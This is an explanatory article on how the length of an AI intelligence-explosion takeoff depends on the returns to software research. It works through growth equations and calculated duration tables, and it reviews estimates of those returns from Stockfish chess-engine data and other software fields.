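# How sensitive is AI takeoff duration to the returns on software research?

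## The returns parameter and why one is the dividing line

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) becomes very fast and keeps accelerating, because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Economists who have since modelled the process dispute that certainty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion, since later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. In the standard model, whether an explosion occurs depends on a single ratio, the returns to software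 research, written r.

Much of the recent work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves only its own software (algorithms, training methods, data, the tools around a model) while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. This work focuses on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips typically need years of manufacturing and construction (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Models of such an explosion start from full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. AI has not reached that point, though it may be getting close. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human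 supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

### Two forces in a loop

AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The first round of this loop could add a lot of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer has enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. The initial speed-up is the resulting one-time jump in the pace of progress. The parameter r determines whether the pace then rises or falls from its new level.

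Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought. In the model, progress consists of papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and enough papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the second six and the third eighteen. The first doubling then takes one researcher two months, the second takes two researchers three months, and the third takes four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

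Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings last 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on. That series adds up to 8 months, when efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite.

Research gets harder in both cases, so the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress breaks even when the number of papers needed also doubles, from two to four to eight, and every doubling takes two months.

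### The law of motion

The equation behind nearly all of this work comes from economics. Earlier models of research-driven growth predicted that a larger research effort would mean faster growth, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted them and proposed a modified model. The version in Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, with E for research effort and a constant θ for the overall pace, is:

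growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, it is a single measure of software quality, usually how efficiently the software turns computing power into performance. The growth rate of A is proportional, as in "40% a year".

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress goes when research effort rises at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so the pace doubles if λ is one but rises only 41% if λ is 0.5. λ can be below one because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.

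The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology gets better. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given effort can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. This is called the fishing-out effect, because the easiest improvements are found first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, a gain that researchers can make only once. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is an example of a small β. Jones reports that chip density grew at about 35% a year for decades while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, which implies a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3.

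The returns to software research, r, are λ divided by β. Integrating the equation shows that A^β grows linearly with cumulative research effort, after a discount for duplication. When effort has been growing steadily for a long time, each doubling of cumulative effort therefore multiplies A by 2^(λ/β). So r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ set at one, the figures above give an r of about 5 for chip density and a third for the US economy. In the toy model, r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating case.

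This definition is the same whether people or machines do the research. That makes r useful for forecasting, because economists can try to estimate it from the record of human research before full automation.

### Closing the loop

While E is a number of people, there is no explosion in the equation. Hold E fixed and growth slows as A rises, for any positive β. Full automation changes where E comes from. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from a research group that studies trends in AI, A is the number of human-equivalent research hours that AI systems deliver for a given amount of computation. Total research effort is then that efficiency multiplied by the stock of compute, c, which stays fixed:

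E = cA

Putting this into the law of motion gives:

growth rate of A = θ × (cA)^λ × A^(−β) = θc^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything in front of the final A is constant, so the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is larger than one) and falls if λ is smaller. Doubling software quality doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy improvements, which divides the pace by 2^β. Compute and θ affect the initial pace, but not which of these two effects is larger.

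Five invented pairs of values show how this plays out.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | 1 + λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 |

As the table shows, r alone determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but how quickly they do so also depends on λ. When r is 2, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last if λ is 0.5, and 71% as long if λ is 1.

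The other is that r doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Some authors work with the exponent in the fourth column, which is the power of A in the equation for the absolute change in A rather than its growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls that exponent r. Cunningham and colleagues call it "total elasticity". Its threshold is also one, since 1 + λ − β exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β, so the two quantities are easy to confuse. Away from the threshold they differ. For example, a ratio of 2 can go with an exponent of 1.25 or 1.5. From here on, r always means λ/β.

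The step E = cA is more doubtful than the algebra around it. Chan and colleagues separate two cases. If software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, the same chips can run proportionally more of them, and the step is sound. If progress makes each system more capable, the step requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". Ord says that a model built on efficiency really describes a "labour explosion", and treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also be raising its own intelligence.

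Tadepalli objects to the single measure because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model gives efficiency and capability separate returns, and the smaller one has to exceed one. The error could therefore be in either direction. All these versions also leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be a bottleneck and has its own literature.

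### Three regimes

With λ and β constant, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path.

When r is below one, software in the model keeps improving without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the first row of the table, for example, A grows by the same absolute amount every month, so a monthly gain that once doubled A later adds only a few per cent. Growth can still be very fast early on if the initial speed-up is large.

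When r is exactly one, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes.

When r is above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times form a geometric series with a finite sum (8 months in the toy model), so A goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date a singularity. Epoch AI calls the two main outcomes "foom", where progress accelerates, and "fizzle", where it slows, using labels from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

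In this model, any lasting acceleration ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this link depends on the form of the equation, so a singularity requires stronger assumptions than acceleration alone. If the absolute change in A were proportional to A × log(A), A would eventually outgrow any exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. The same holds when improvement comes in discrete rounds of fixed length.

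Economists call the middle regime a knife-edge case. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Jones explains why such cases make them uncomfortable. Steady exponential growth requires an exactly linear differential equation, and the slightest departure leaves either no long-run growth or growth rates that explode. One can accept such a condition if there is a reason for it, and Jones finds one in population, where the number of births is naturally proportional to the number of people. Nothing comparable ties λ to β in software research. Since λ describes how well researchers work in parallel and β describes how fast good ideas run out, it would be a coincidence if they were equal.

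The Forethought report suggests that progress could stay near the dividing line if people restricted AI whenever progress seemed too fast and eased the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. That would be a result of policy rather than a property of the research itself.

Crossing the threshold at r = 1 need not change growth abruptly in practice. If λ exceeds β by 0.05, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last, and after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the growth rate is only 41% higher than at the start. If λ falls short of β by the same amount, the growth rate after ten doublings is 29% lower. Although the first path leads to infinity and the second to ever slower growth, an observer would struggle to tell them apart for a long while. How the time to reach a given level varies with r must therefore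 be calculated separately from the threshold.

### From infinity to the window

Nobody seems to take the infinity literally. Ord is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". He treats a singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before that date. Chan and colleagues name two of the constraints the model ignores: researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can only run so fast. Jones, who derives a singularity from fully automated research, adds that if a best possible idea exists, technology in the model reaches that ceiling in finite time instead of growing to infinity.

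Software efficiency has a ceiling, called the effective limit, beyond which no amount of research can improve it. Forethought notes that r is zero at this limit because further research has no effect. So if r starts above one, it must fall below one before software reaches the limit. We don't know where the limit is. If it is many doublings above the first fully automated systems, accelerating progress could make software vastly more efficient before it levels off.

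The date at which these models reach infinity means little, so their useful output is the time between two finite points. The takeoff duration, or window, is the modelled time from full automation to a chosen level of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. Any estimate of the window has to state that level, because a window that ends at a hundredfold gain in software quality differs from one that ends at a millionfold gain, even in the same model with the same r.

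A shorter window leaves less time to slow the process, redirect it or prepare for its results. Chan and colleagues observe that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so in a short window only those prepared beforehand would help. Speed also favours some activities over others. For example, AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to each patient. Ord adds that when progress is fast, being a few months behind the leading AI system means a much larger gap in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

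## How long takeoff lasts when returns stay constant

The simplest way to turn r into a duration is to hold it constant and add up the time each doubling takes. Chan and colleagues do this in the supplement to their paper and find that about 17 months after full automation, software progress would be ten times faster than it is today. The calculation takes only a few lines, so it is easy to see which inputs the answer depends on.

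### From a 4.5-month doubling to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Since λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which lets them use the formula for a geometric series. For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone need to double the efficiency of AI training. The total is:

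4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The individual doublings look like this:

| Doubling | Length (months) | Time since full automation (months) | Growth rate afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
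| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

The rounding makes little difference. In the exact solution to the law of motion, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value at 17.1 months and becomes infinite at 19.0 months. Whenever r is above one, the growth rate in this model has risen tenfold when a tenth of the time to infinity remains, whatever the other parameters. Here, that leaves less than two months before the equation breaks down. By the ninth doubling, software in this model is doubling every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

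The assumed starting pace is probably too slow. A first doubling of 4.5 months matches today's rate, as if millions of automated researchers made no immediate difference. If full automation immediately made progress eight times faster, the first doubling would take 17 days. The pace would pass ten times today's after about two weeks, since it would only have to rise by another 25%.

A lower λ, by contrast, would make takeoff longer. Tadepalli and Ord both write the law of motion with λ no higher than one, to allow for the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ at 1.40, doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times faster. If r stays at 1.39, the 17 months become 23 with λ at one and six years with λ at 0.3.

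### A formula for any r

The general rule comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Research there has two inputs, AI labour and compute for experiments, and labour has a weight of α:

research effort = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

Compute stays fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. Doubling software quality therefore doubles labour, which multiplies effort by 2^α and the pace of progress by 2^(λα), before accounting for the fishing-out effect. Forethought writes p for λα, so p is the number of times the pace would double if the amount of AI labour doubled overnight. At p = 0.3, doubling labour makes progress only 23% faster. When labour is the only input, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, α is 1 and p equals λ.

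With compute in the picture, r is p/β instead of λ/β, and the dividing line is still one. Each doubling takes q times as long as the one before it, where:

q = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

For the 17-month calculation the exponent is 1.40 × (1/1.386 − 1), or −0.39, as before.

The rest is addition. If the first doubling takes a time D, the second takes Dq, the third Dq², and so on. The time for N doublings is:

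T = D × (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

When r is one, every doubling takes the same time and T is simply N × D.

N, the number of doublings, depends on the gain in software quality chosen as the end of takeoff. Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, and twenty are a millionfold gain. The duration of takeoff is proportional to D, so halving D halves the duration for any value of r. The initial speed-up affects the duration only through D.

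The sign of the exponent depends on r, but its size also depends on p. In Forethought's example, r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, so the pace doubles 0.18 times with each doubling of software, or once for every five or six doublings. With the numbers that Chan and colleagues use, the pace doubles once for every 2.6 doublings of software, so progress accelerates more than twice as fast even though their r is much lower.

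### Nothing jumps at r = 1

T changes smoothly as r passes through 1, even though the fraction in its formula is undefined there because 1 − q is zero. The fraction is shorthand for the sum 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1), which has a fixed number of terms that each change smoothly with r. With twenty terms, the sum is nearly the same whether q is slightly above or slightly below one.

The time to reach infinity, by contrast, is a sum of infinitely many terms. The sum is D/(1 − q) if q is below one, and infinite otherwise. Ord makes the same distinction between finite and infinite levels for any law of motion. If f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A, the time to reach a higher level is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to that level. The time to reach infinity is the same integral with no upper limit. A small change in an exponent changes the first integral only slightly, but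 it can change the second from finite to infinite.

According to Tadepalli, the effect of crossing r = 1 is gradual because each additional 1% of cumulative research changes the growth rate by (r − 1)%, which is only 0.01% at r = 1.01.

Whether r exceeds one matters much more for when progress reaches a given pace than for when software reaches a given level. If r is one or less and compute is fixed, progress never becomes ten times faster than it was at the start. If r is 1.01 and the other inputs are those of Chan and colleagues, it becomes ten times faster after 35 years. But the nine doublings that make software 512 times better, which take 17 months in their calculation, would take 39 months at r = 1.01 and 40.5 months at r = 1.

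### How long a millionfold gain takes

The durations below are new calculations from the formula, not published results. They use D = 0.375 months (about eleven days) and p = 0.3, the central values in Forethought's simulation. D is a recent doubling time of three months divided by an initial speed-up of eight. The table uses twenty doublings as a proxy for the distance to superintelligence. On Forethought's measure of software, twenty doublings would let the same chips do as much research as if they ran a million times as many copies of the original AI researchers. Nobody knows where superintelligence begins on this scale, so the table also shows ten doublings.

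| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.366 | 22 months | 44 years | never |
| 0.6 | 1.149 | 7.6 months | 3.2 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.053 | 4.8 months | 13 months | never |
| 0.9 | 1.023 | 4.2 months | 9.4 months | never |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months | never |
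| 1.01 | 0.998 | 3.7 months | 7.4 months | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 0.966 | 3.2 months | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 0.901 | 2.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.861 | 2.1 months | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |

Raising returns from 1 to 1.01 gives the model a singularity, but only after 15 years. A millionfold gain takes a little over seven months in both cases, and the two times differ by about four days.

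Tadepalli's central estimates of r fall on either side of one, at 1.07 for efficiency alone and 0.99 for whichever of efficiency and capability is lower. On the usual classification, software explodes in the first case and fizzles in the second. Tadepalli writes that, given the state of the data, "there is no meaningful difference" between the two numbers. The windows are also similar. With these values of D and p, a millionfold gain takes 6.6 months at 1.07 and 7.7 months at 0.99. The probability that r exceeds one is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a short window.

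A fizzle can also be very fast. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, twenty doublings would take five years. With r at 0.8 they take 13 months, because the initial speed-up more than offsets the later slowdown. With r at 0.4 they take 44 years, but the last doubling accounts for nearly 12 of those years. The first ten take 22 months, compared with 30 months at the recent pace. So a low r delays a distant level of superintelligence much more than a nearby one.

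In the table, lowering r lengthens the window far more than raising it shortens the window. Going from r = 1 to 0.4 multiplies the window by 70, while going from 1 to 3.6 only divides it by three. Even if ideas never got harder to find, so that β was zero and r was infinite, each doubling would still take 81% as long as the one before, because p limits how much the extra labour helps. A millionfold gain would then take two months, so no value of r can shorten the window to weeks with these values of D and p.

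In the table, D is the actual length of the first doubling, whereas Forethought calculates doubling times from the growth rate at a given instant. Using Forethought's definition would lengthen the window by 17% at r = 0.4 and change it by less than 8% in the other rows.

Holding r constant over a millionfold gain is a much bigger assumption. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways returns could fall partway, producing what they call a growth spurt. First, AI might speed up only part of the work. If a system needs two processes and AI can reduce the computing used by only one, the computing used by the other limits overall efficiency. Second, some components have little room to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Further out, software also faces the effective limit, and Forethought's simulation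 lets r decline as software approaches it.

A fall in r partway through takeoff would not necessarily lengthen it much. If r starts at 1.2 and drops to 0.8 after ten doublings, progress accelerates for the first half of the doublings and slows for the second. The drop prevents a singularity, but the millionfold gain still takes only 6.6 months instead of 5.5. A larger fall would add more time, especially if it came early, when most of the gain was still to come.

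### Why p and the finish line matter so much

The effect of r looks mild in that table because p is small. The next table, also a new calculation, returns to Chan and colleagues' values of p = 1.40 and D = 4.5 months and varies r. Their calculation covers nine doublings with r = 1.39.

| r | Nine doublings (a 512-fold gain) | Twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56,000 years | 500 billion years |
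| 0.8 | 11 years | 173 years |
| 0.9 | 5.4 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.01 | 3.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 8.9 months | 8.9 months |

D is now twelve times as long, so dividing the last column by twelve isolates the effect of p. At r = 1 the window is still 7.5 months, because p has no effect there. At r = 0.8 it is 14 years instead of 13 months, and at r = 1.2 it is 2.4 months instead of 5.5. The window at r = 0.8 is now 72 times as long as the window at r = 1.2, compared with 2.3 times when p = 0.3.

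The total change in pace over the whole takeoff is different, however. After N doublings, the pace has doubled N × p × (1 − 1/r) times, or halved if that number is negative. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.8, progress after a millionfold gain is about a third as fast as at the start. With p = 1.4 and the same r, it is 128 times slower than at the start, and the last few doublings take most of the time.

N affects the sensitivity to r in the same way as p does. With p back at 0.3, a thousandfold gain takes 1.5 times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2, a millionfold gain takes 2.3 times as long, and a trillionfold gain takes six times as long. A disagreement about r can therefore be nearly irrelevant to someone who thinks superintelligence requires only a small gain over the first fully automated systems, but decisive for someone who thinks it requires a very large one.

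Differentiating the sum at r = 1 shows that, near this threshold, raising r by 1% shortens the window by about 0.35 × p × (N − 1) per cent. For a millionfold gain, that is 2% with p = 0.3 and 9% with p = 1.4. By comparison, raising the initial speed-up by 1% always shortens the window by about 1%.

When r is well above one, the number of doublings counted as takeoff barely affects how long it lasts. At r = 3.6 in the second table, nine and twenty doublings take the same time to within a day, because the last eleven happen almost at once. The first doubling or two take up nearly all the time, so the duration depends mostly on D. If p were 1.4 and full automation also brought the eightfold speed-up assumed earlier, a millionfold gain at r = 3.6 would take about five weeks.

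A p of 1.4 is implausible, though, because p can't exceed λ, and λ shouldn't exceed one. At p = 1, the highest value the usual model allows, and with D again at 0.375 months, a millionfold gain takes five years at r = 0.8 and three months at r = 1.2, which is still a 20-fold difference. So how much r affects the window depends largely on p, which gets much less attention than r.

The two tables also measure software differently. The 4.5-month doubling time is for training efficiency. Forethought counts software as having doubled when it is as useful for research as twice as many copies of the AI, and guesses that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two of these. Twenty doublings in the second table could therefore equal about forty in the first. When windows from different models differ, the gap may come from how each model measures software rather than from r.

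### When compute keeps growing

Everything so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. If the stock keeps growing, software progress with r below one no longer fades away.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a relation that shows why. When growth is steady, software quality grows r times as fast as research effort. Once AI systems do the research, effort is compute times software quality, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Putting these together:

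growth of software = r × (growth of compute + growth of software)

and therefore:

growth of software = r/(1 − r) × growth of compute

At r = 0.8, software growth settles at four times the growth rate of compute. When compute grows by 1%, software grows by 4% and effort by 5%, which fits because 0.8 × 5 = 4. The multiple is nine at r = 0.9 and two-thirds at r = 0.4. It rises without limit as r approaches one, and when r is one or more, software growth never settles at a steady rate. Forethought's equation, in which experiments need compute of their own, gives the same multiples if labour and compute have equal weight and only the compute for experiments grows. Its multiples double if the compute that runs the AI researchers grows as well.

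These rates can be very high. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If that continued after full automation, software would eventually double every 1.7 months at r = 0.8 and every three and a half weeks at r = 0.9. Software doubles every 4.5 months today, so the second case is nearly six times as fast, even though r stays below one. Starting from today's pace, software would reach half of that final rate in about 11 months if p is 1.4, and in a little over four years if p is 0.3.

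So acceleration alone doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. Even at exactly r = 1, software's growth rate rises exponentially along with compute instead of staying constant. This gives the doubly exponential growth that Ord places between ordinary exponentials and singularities.

Growing compute also shortens the longest windows the most. The next figures use D and p from the first table. They assume that compute grows 3.3-fold a year and that an increase in compute raises the pace as much as the same proportional increase in software.

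| r | Millionfold gain, fixed compute | Millionfold gain, growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 5.1 months |

Over a few months, chips have little time to accumulate, so holding compute fixed is a good approximation. The drop from 44 years to 7.8 is less reliable than it looks, because it requires the stock of chips to grow about 12,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power and capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may restrict compute long before that.

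However, AI could also speed up the growth of compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even when software alone is too weak to do so. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Loops that run through factories and the wider economy are slower than software loops, so they could shorten a takeoff that would otherwise last decades but would barely affect one that lasts seven months.

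## Estimates from chess engines and other software

The calculations so far took r as given. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure r for software. Its best estimate comes from a chess program, because few other kinds of software have detailed records of both progress and effort. Researchers have since estimated r for AI itself, but several of the problems with those estimates are easier to see in the chess data.

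### Turning chess ratings into software quality

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers track the strength of successive versions in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. Elo doesn't measure efficiency, so Erdil and colleagues converted Elo gains into equivalent increases in computing time. The Stockfish project publishes figures on how many points the engine gains from extra computing time, and in the conversion Erdil and colleagues used, doubling the time adds about 99 points. A version that is 99 points stronger on the same computer therefore counts as a doubling of software quality, and a 300-point improvement counts as roughly an eightfold gain. The resulting dataset has 255 observations over about a decade.

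The conversion uses the same constant throughout. If extra computing time adds fewer points for a strong engine than for a weak one, the method understates recent progress. Ideas would then look harder to find than they are, and the estimate of r would be too low.

They measured research effort by counting tests. Developers test each proposed change to Stockfish on a distributed platform called Fishtest, whose records show how many tests it completed each day. Since tests need computers as well as developers, the count reflects experiments as much as people.

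### Fitting the equation

For any values of λ and β, the law of motion predicts how much A^β should have risen between two measurements, given the tests run in between. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the actual rises vary randomly around these predictions. They then used maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of λ and β that make the observed record most probable.

Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. If the random variation in the model were normally distributed, a jump that large would be nearly impossible and could distort the estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues instead used a family of distributions that allows occasional large upward jumps. Even so, jumps like the one in 2020 are uncommon in their simulations of the fitted model.

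The best fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83. Doubling the number of tests makes progress 31% faster. Each doubling of software quality makes progress 28% slower for a given number of tests. If every doubling of quality also doubled the effort, as in the fully automated loop, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last.

To measure the precision of this estimate, they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, which gave a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of one is 1.13 standard errors above the estimate, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 13% probability that r exceeds one. Epoch AI, where all three worked, calls the result "some weak evidence" against accelerating progress, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

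The 13% accounts only for random variation in the data. It relies on the assumptions that the equation is right, that tests are the right measure of effort, and that the model describes chance correctly. Erdil and colleagues warn that changing the last assumption alone can change estimates of r substantially. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas to try. Depending on how they react, this could make effort look more or less effective than it is. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only through effort, but Erdil and colleagues looked and found nothing suitable.

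There is at least decent evidence that testing effort has some effect. If λ were zero, meaning that effort had no effect, the statistical test would produce a result this strong only about 0.4% of the time. The paper also fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and checked it against the rest. The version that included effort made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version without it did. The paper calls this advantage slight. The 80% cut-off was chosen so that the 2020 jump would fall in the first part.

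If the first doubling takes eleven days and p is 0.3, as before, a millionfold gain takes a little under 12 months at an r of 0.83. It takes 22 months if r is one standard error lower and 8 months if r is one standard error higher.

### What a simpler calculation would have found

Erdil and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which they call naive. It divides the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so this method gives an r of 2.4. That is above one and nearly three times the fitted value, which is below one.

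Dividing growth rates works when effort and quality have both grown steadily for long enough to settle into a stable relationship, which had not happened with Stockfish. With r at 0.83, tests growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted model, growth of 55% is a temporary burst that fades as the easy improvements run out, whereas the naive method treats it as the steady rate. The method can also work without steady growth if λ is large, but Stockfish's λ is small.

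The problem is relevant to AI because later estimates often use the same shortcut. Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli both derive returns from the ratio of two growth rates, since there is no public record of AI research as detailed as Stockfish's.

Forethought applies the shortcut to algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median improvement on very large problems was 28% a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014, so r would be about 4. Forethought advises taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt". Besides the problem with the method, programming employment is a poor measure of research on algorithms.

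### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four other kinds of software, with far less data. Computer vision programs interpret images. Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, and the measure here is how much experience they need to reach a given level of performance. SAT solvers check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best solution to problems with linear goals and constraints, such as scheduling.

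The researchers had a single average rate of improvement for each field. They measured effort by counting the different people who wrote relevant papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90% interval for r | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
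| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The median estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers are all above one, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes one. Epoch AI's summary describes none of the four results as statistically significant, which doesn't match the SAT interval in the paper. Under the model, the probability that r exceeds one is more than 75% for both computer vision and reinforcement learning, compared with 13% for chess.

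The data behind the SAT result are among the weakest, even though it looks like the firmest evidence for high returns. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the abstract of another paper, which reported that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling time of Moore's Law.

The author counts are another problem. The last column of the table implies that the number of authors in computer vision doubled about every 13 months, while the number working on SAT solvers took more than eight years to double. Much of the difference in r comes from this gap. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers also involved deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks. Deep learning was then a young field growing from a small base, so a broader count would probably have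 grown more slowly and given a higher r. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice and that the data are too sparse to settle it.

### How much comes from the prior

One growth rate per field is not enough to determine a unique best fit, because the model has four unknowns: λ, β, the overall pace and the amount of random variation. A low λ with a low β can produce the same average growth as a high λ with a high β, and a fast start followed by sharply diminishing returns can produce the same average as a slower, steadier path.

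Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference. This method starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and then gives more weight to values that would have made the observation likely. Their priors for λ and β were wide, each with a median of one and a middle 90% from 0.08 to 12.7. The prior for r also had a median of one, with a middle 90% from 0.03 to 37.5.

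A single growth rate narrowed that range to 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, but part of this precision comes from another assumption. The model requires an estimate of how fast software would be improving at the start of the period, and Erdil and colleagues set this by assuming that effort and quality typically grow together at steady rates. The prior therefore favours values of r close to the naive estimate. In computer vision the two are almost the same, at 1.44 and 1.45. In linear programming they are further apart, because the model attributes some of the slow progress to diminishing returns.

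The assumption of steady growth failed badly in chess, where the data could test it. If the ratio of growth rates overstated r by as much in computer vision as it did in Stockfish, the true value would be about 0.5 instead of 1.4. One average growth rate isn't enough to tell whether the ratio overstates r by that much. Erdil and colleagues still prefer their Bayesian estimates to the naive ones, which depend on the same model but don't show the uncertainty. They add that the Bayesian intervals don't capture all of the uncertainty, since a single data point isn't enough to tell whether the model fits.

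### Why λ and β are hard to separate

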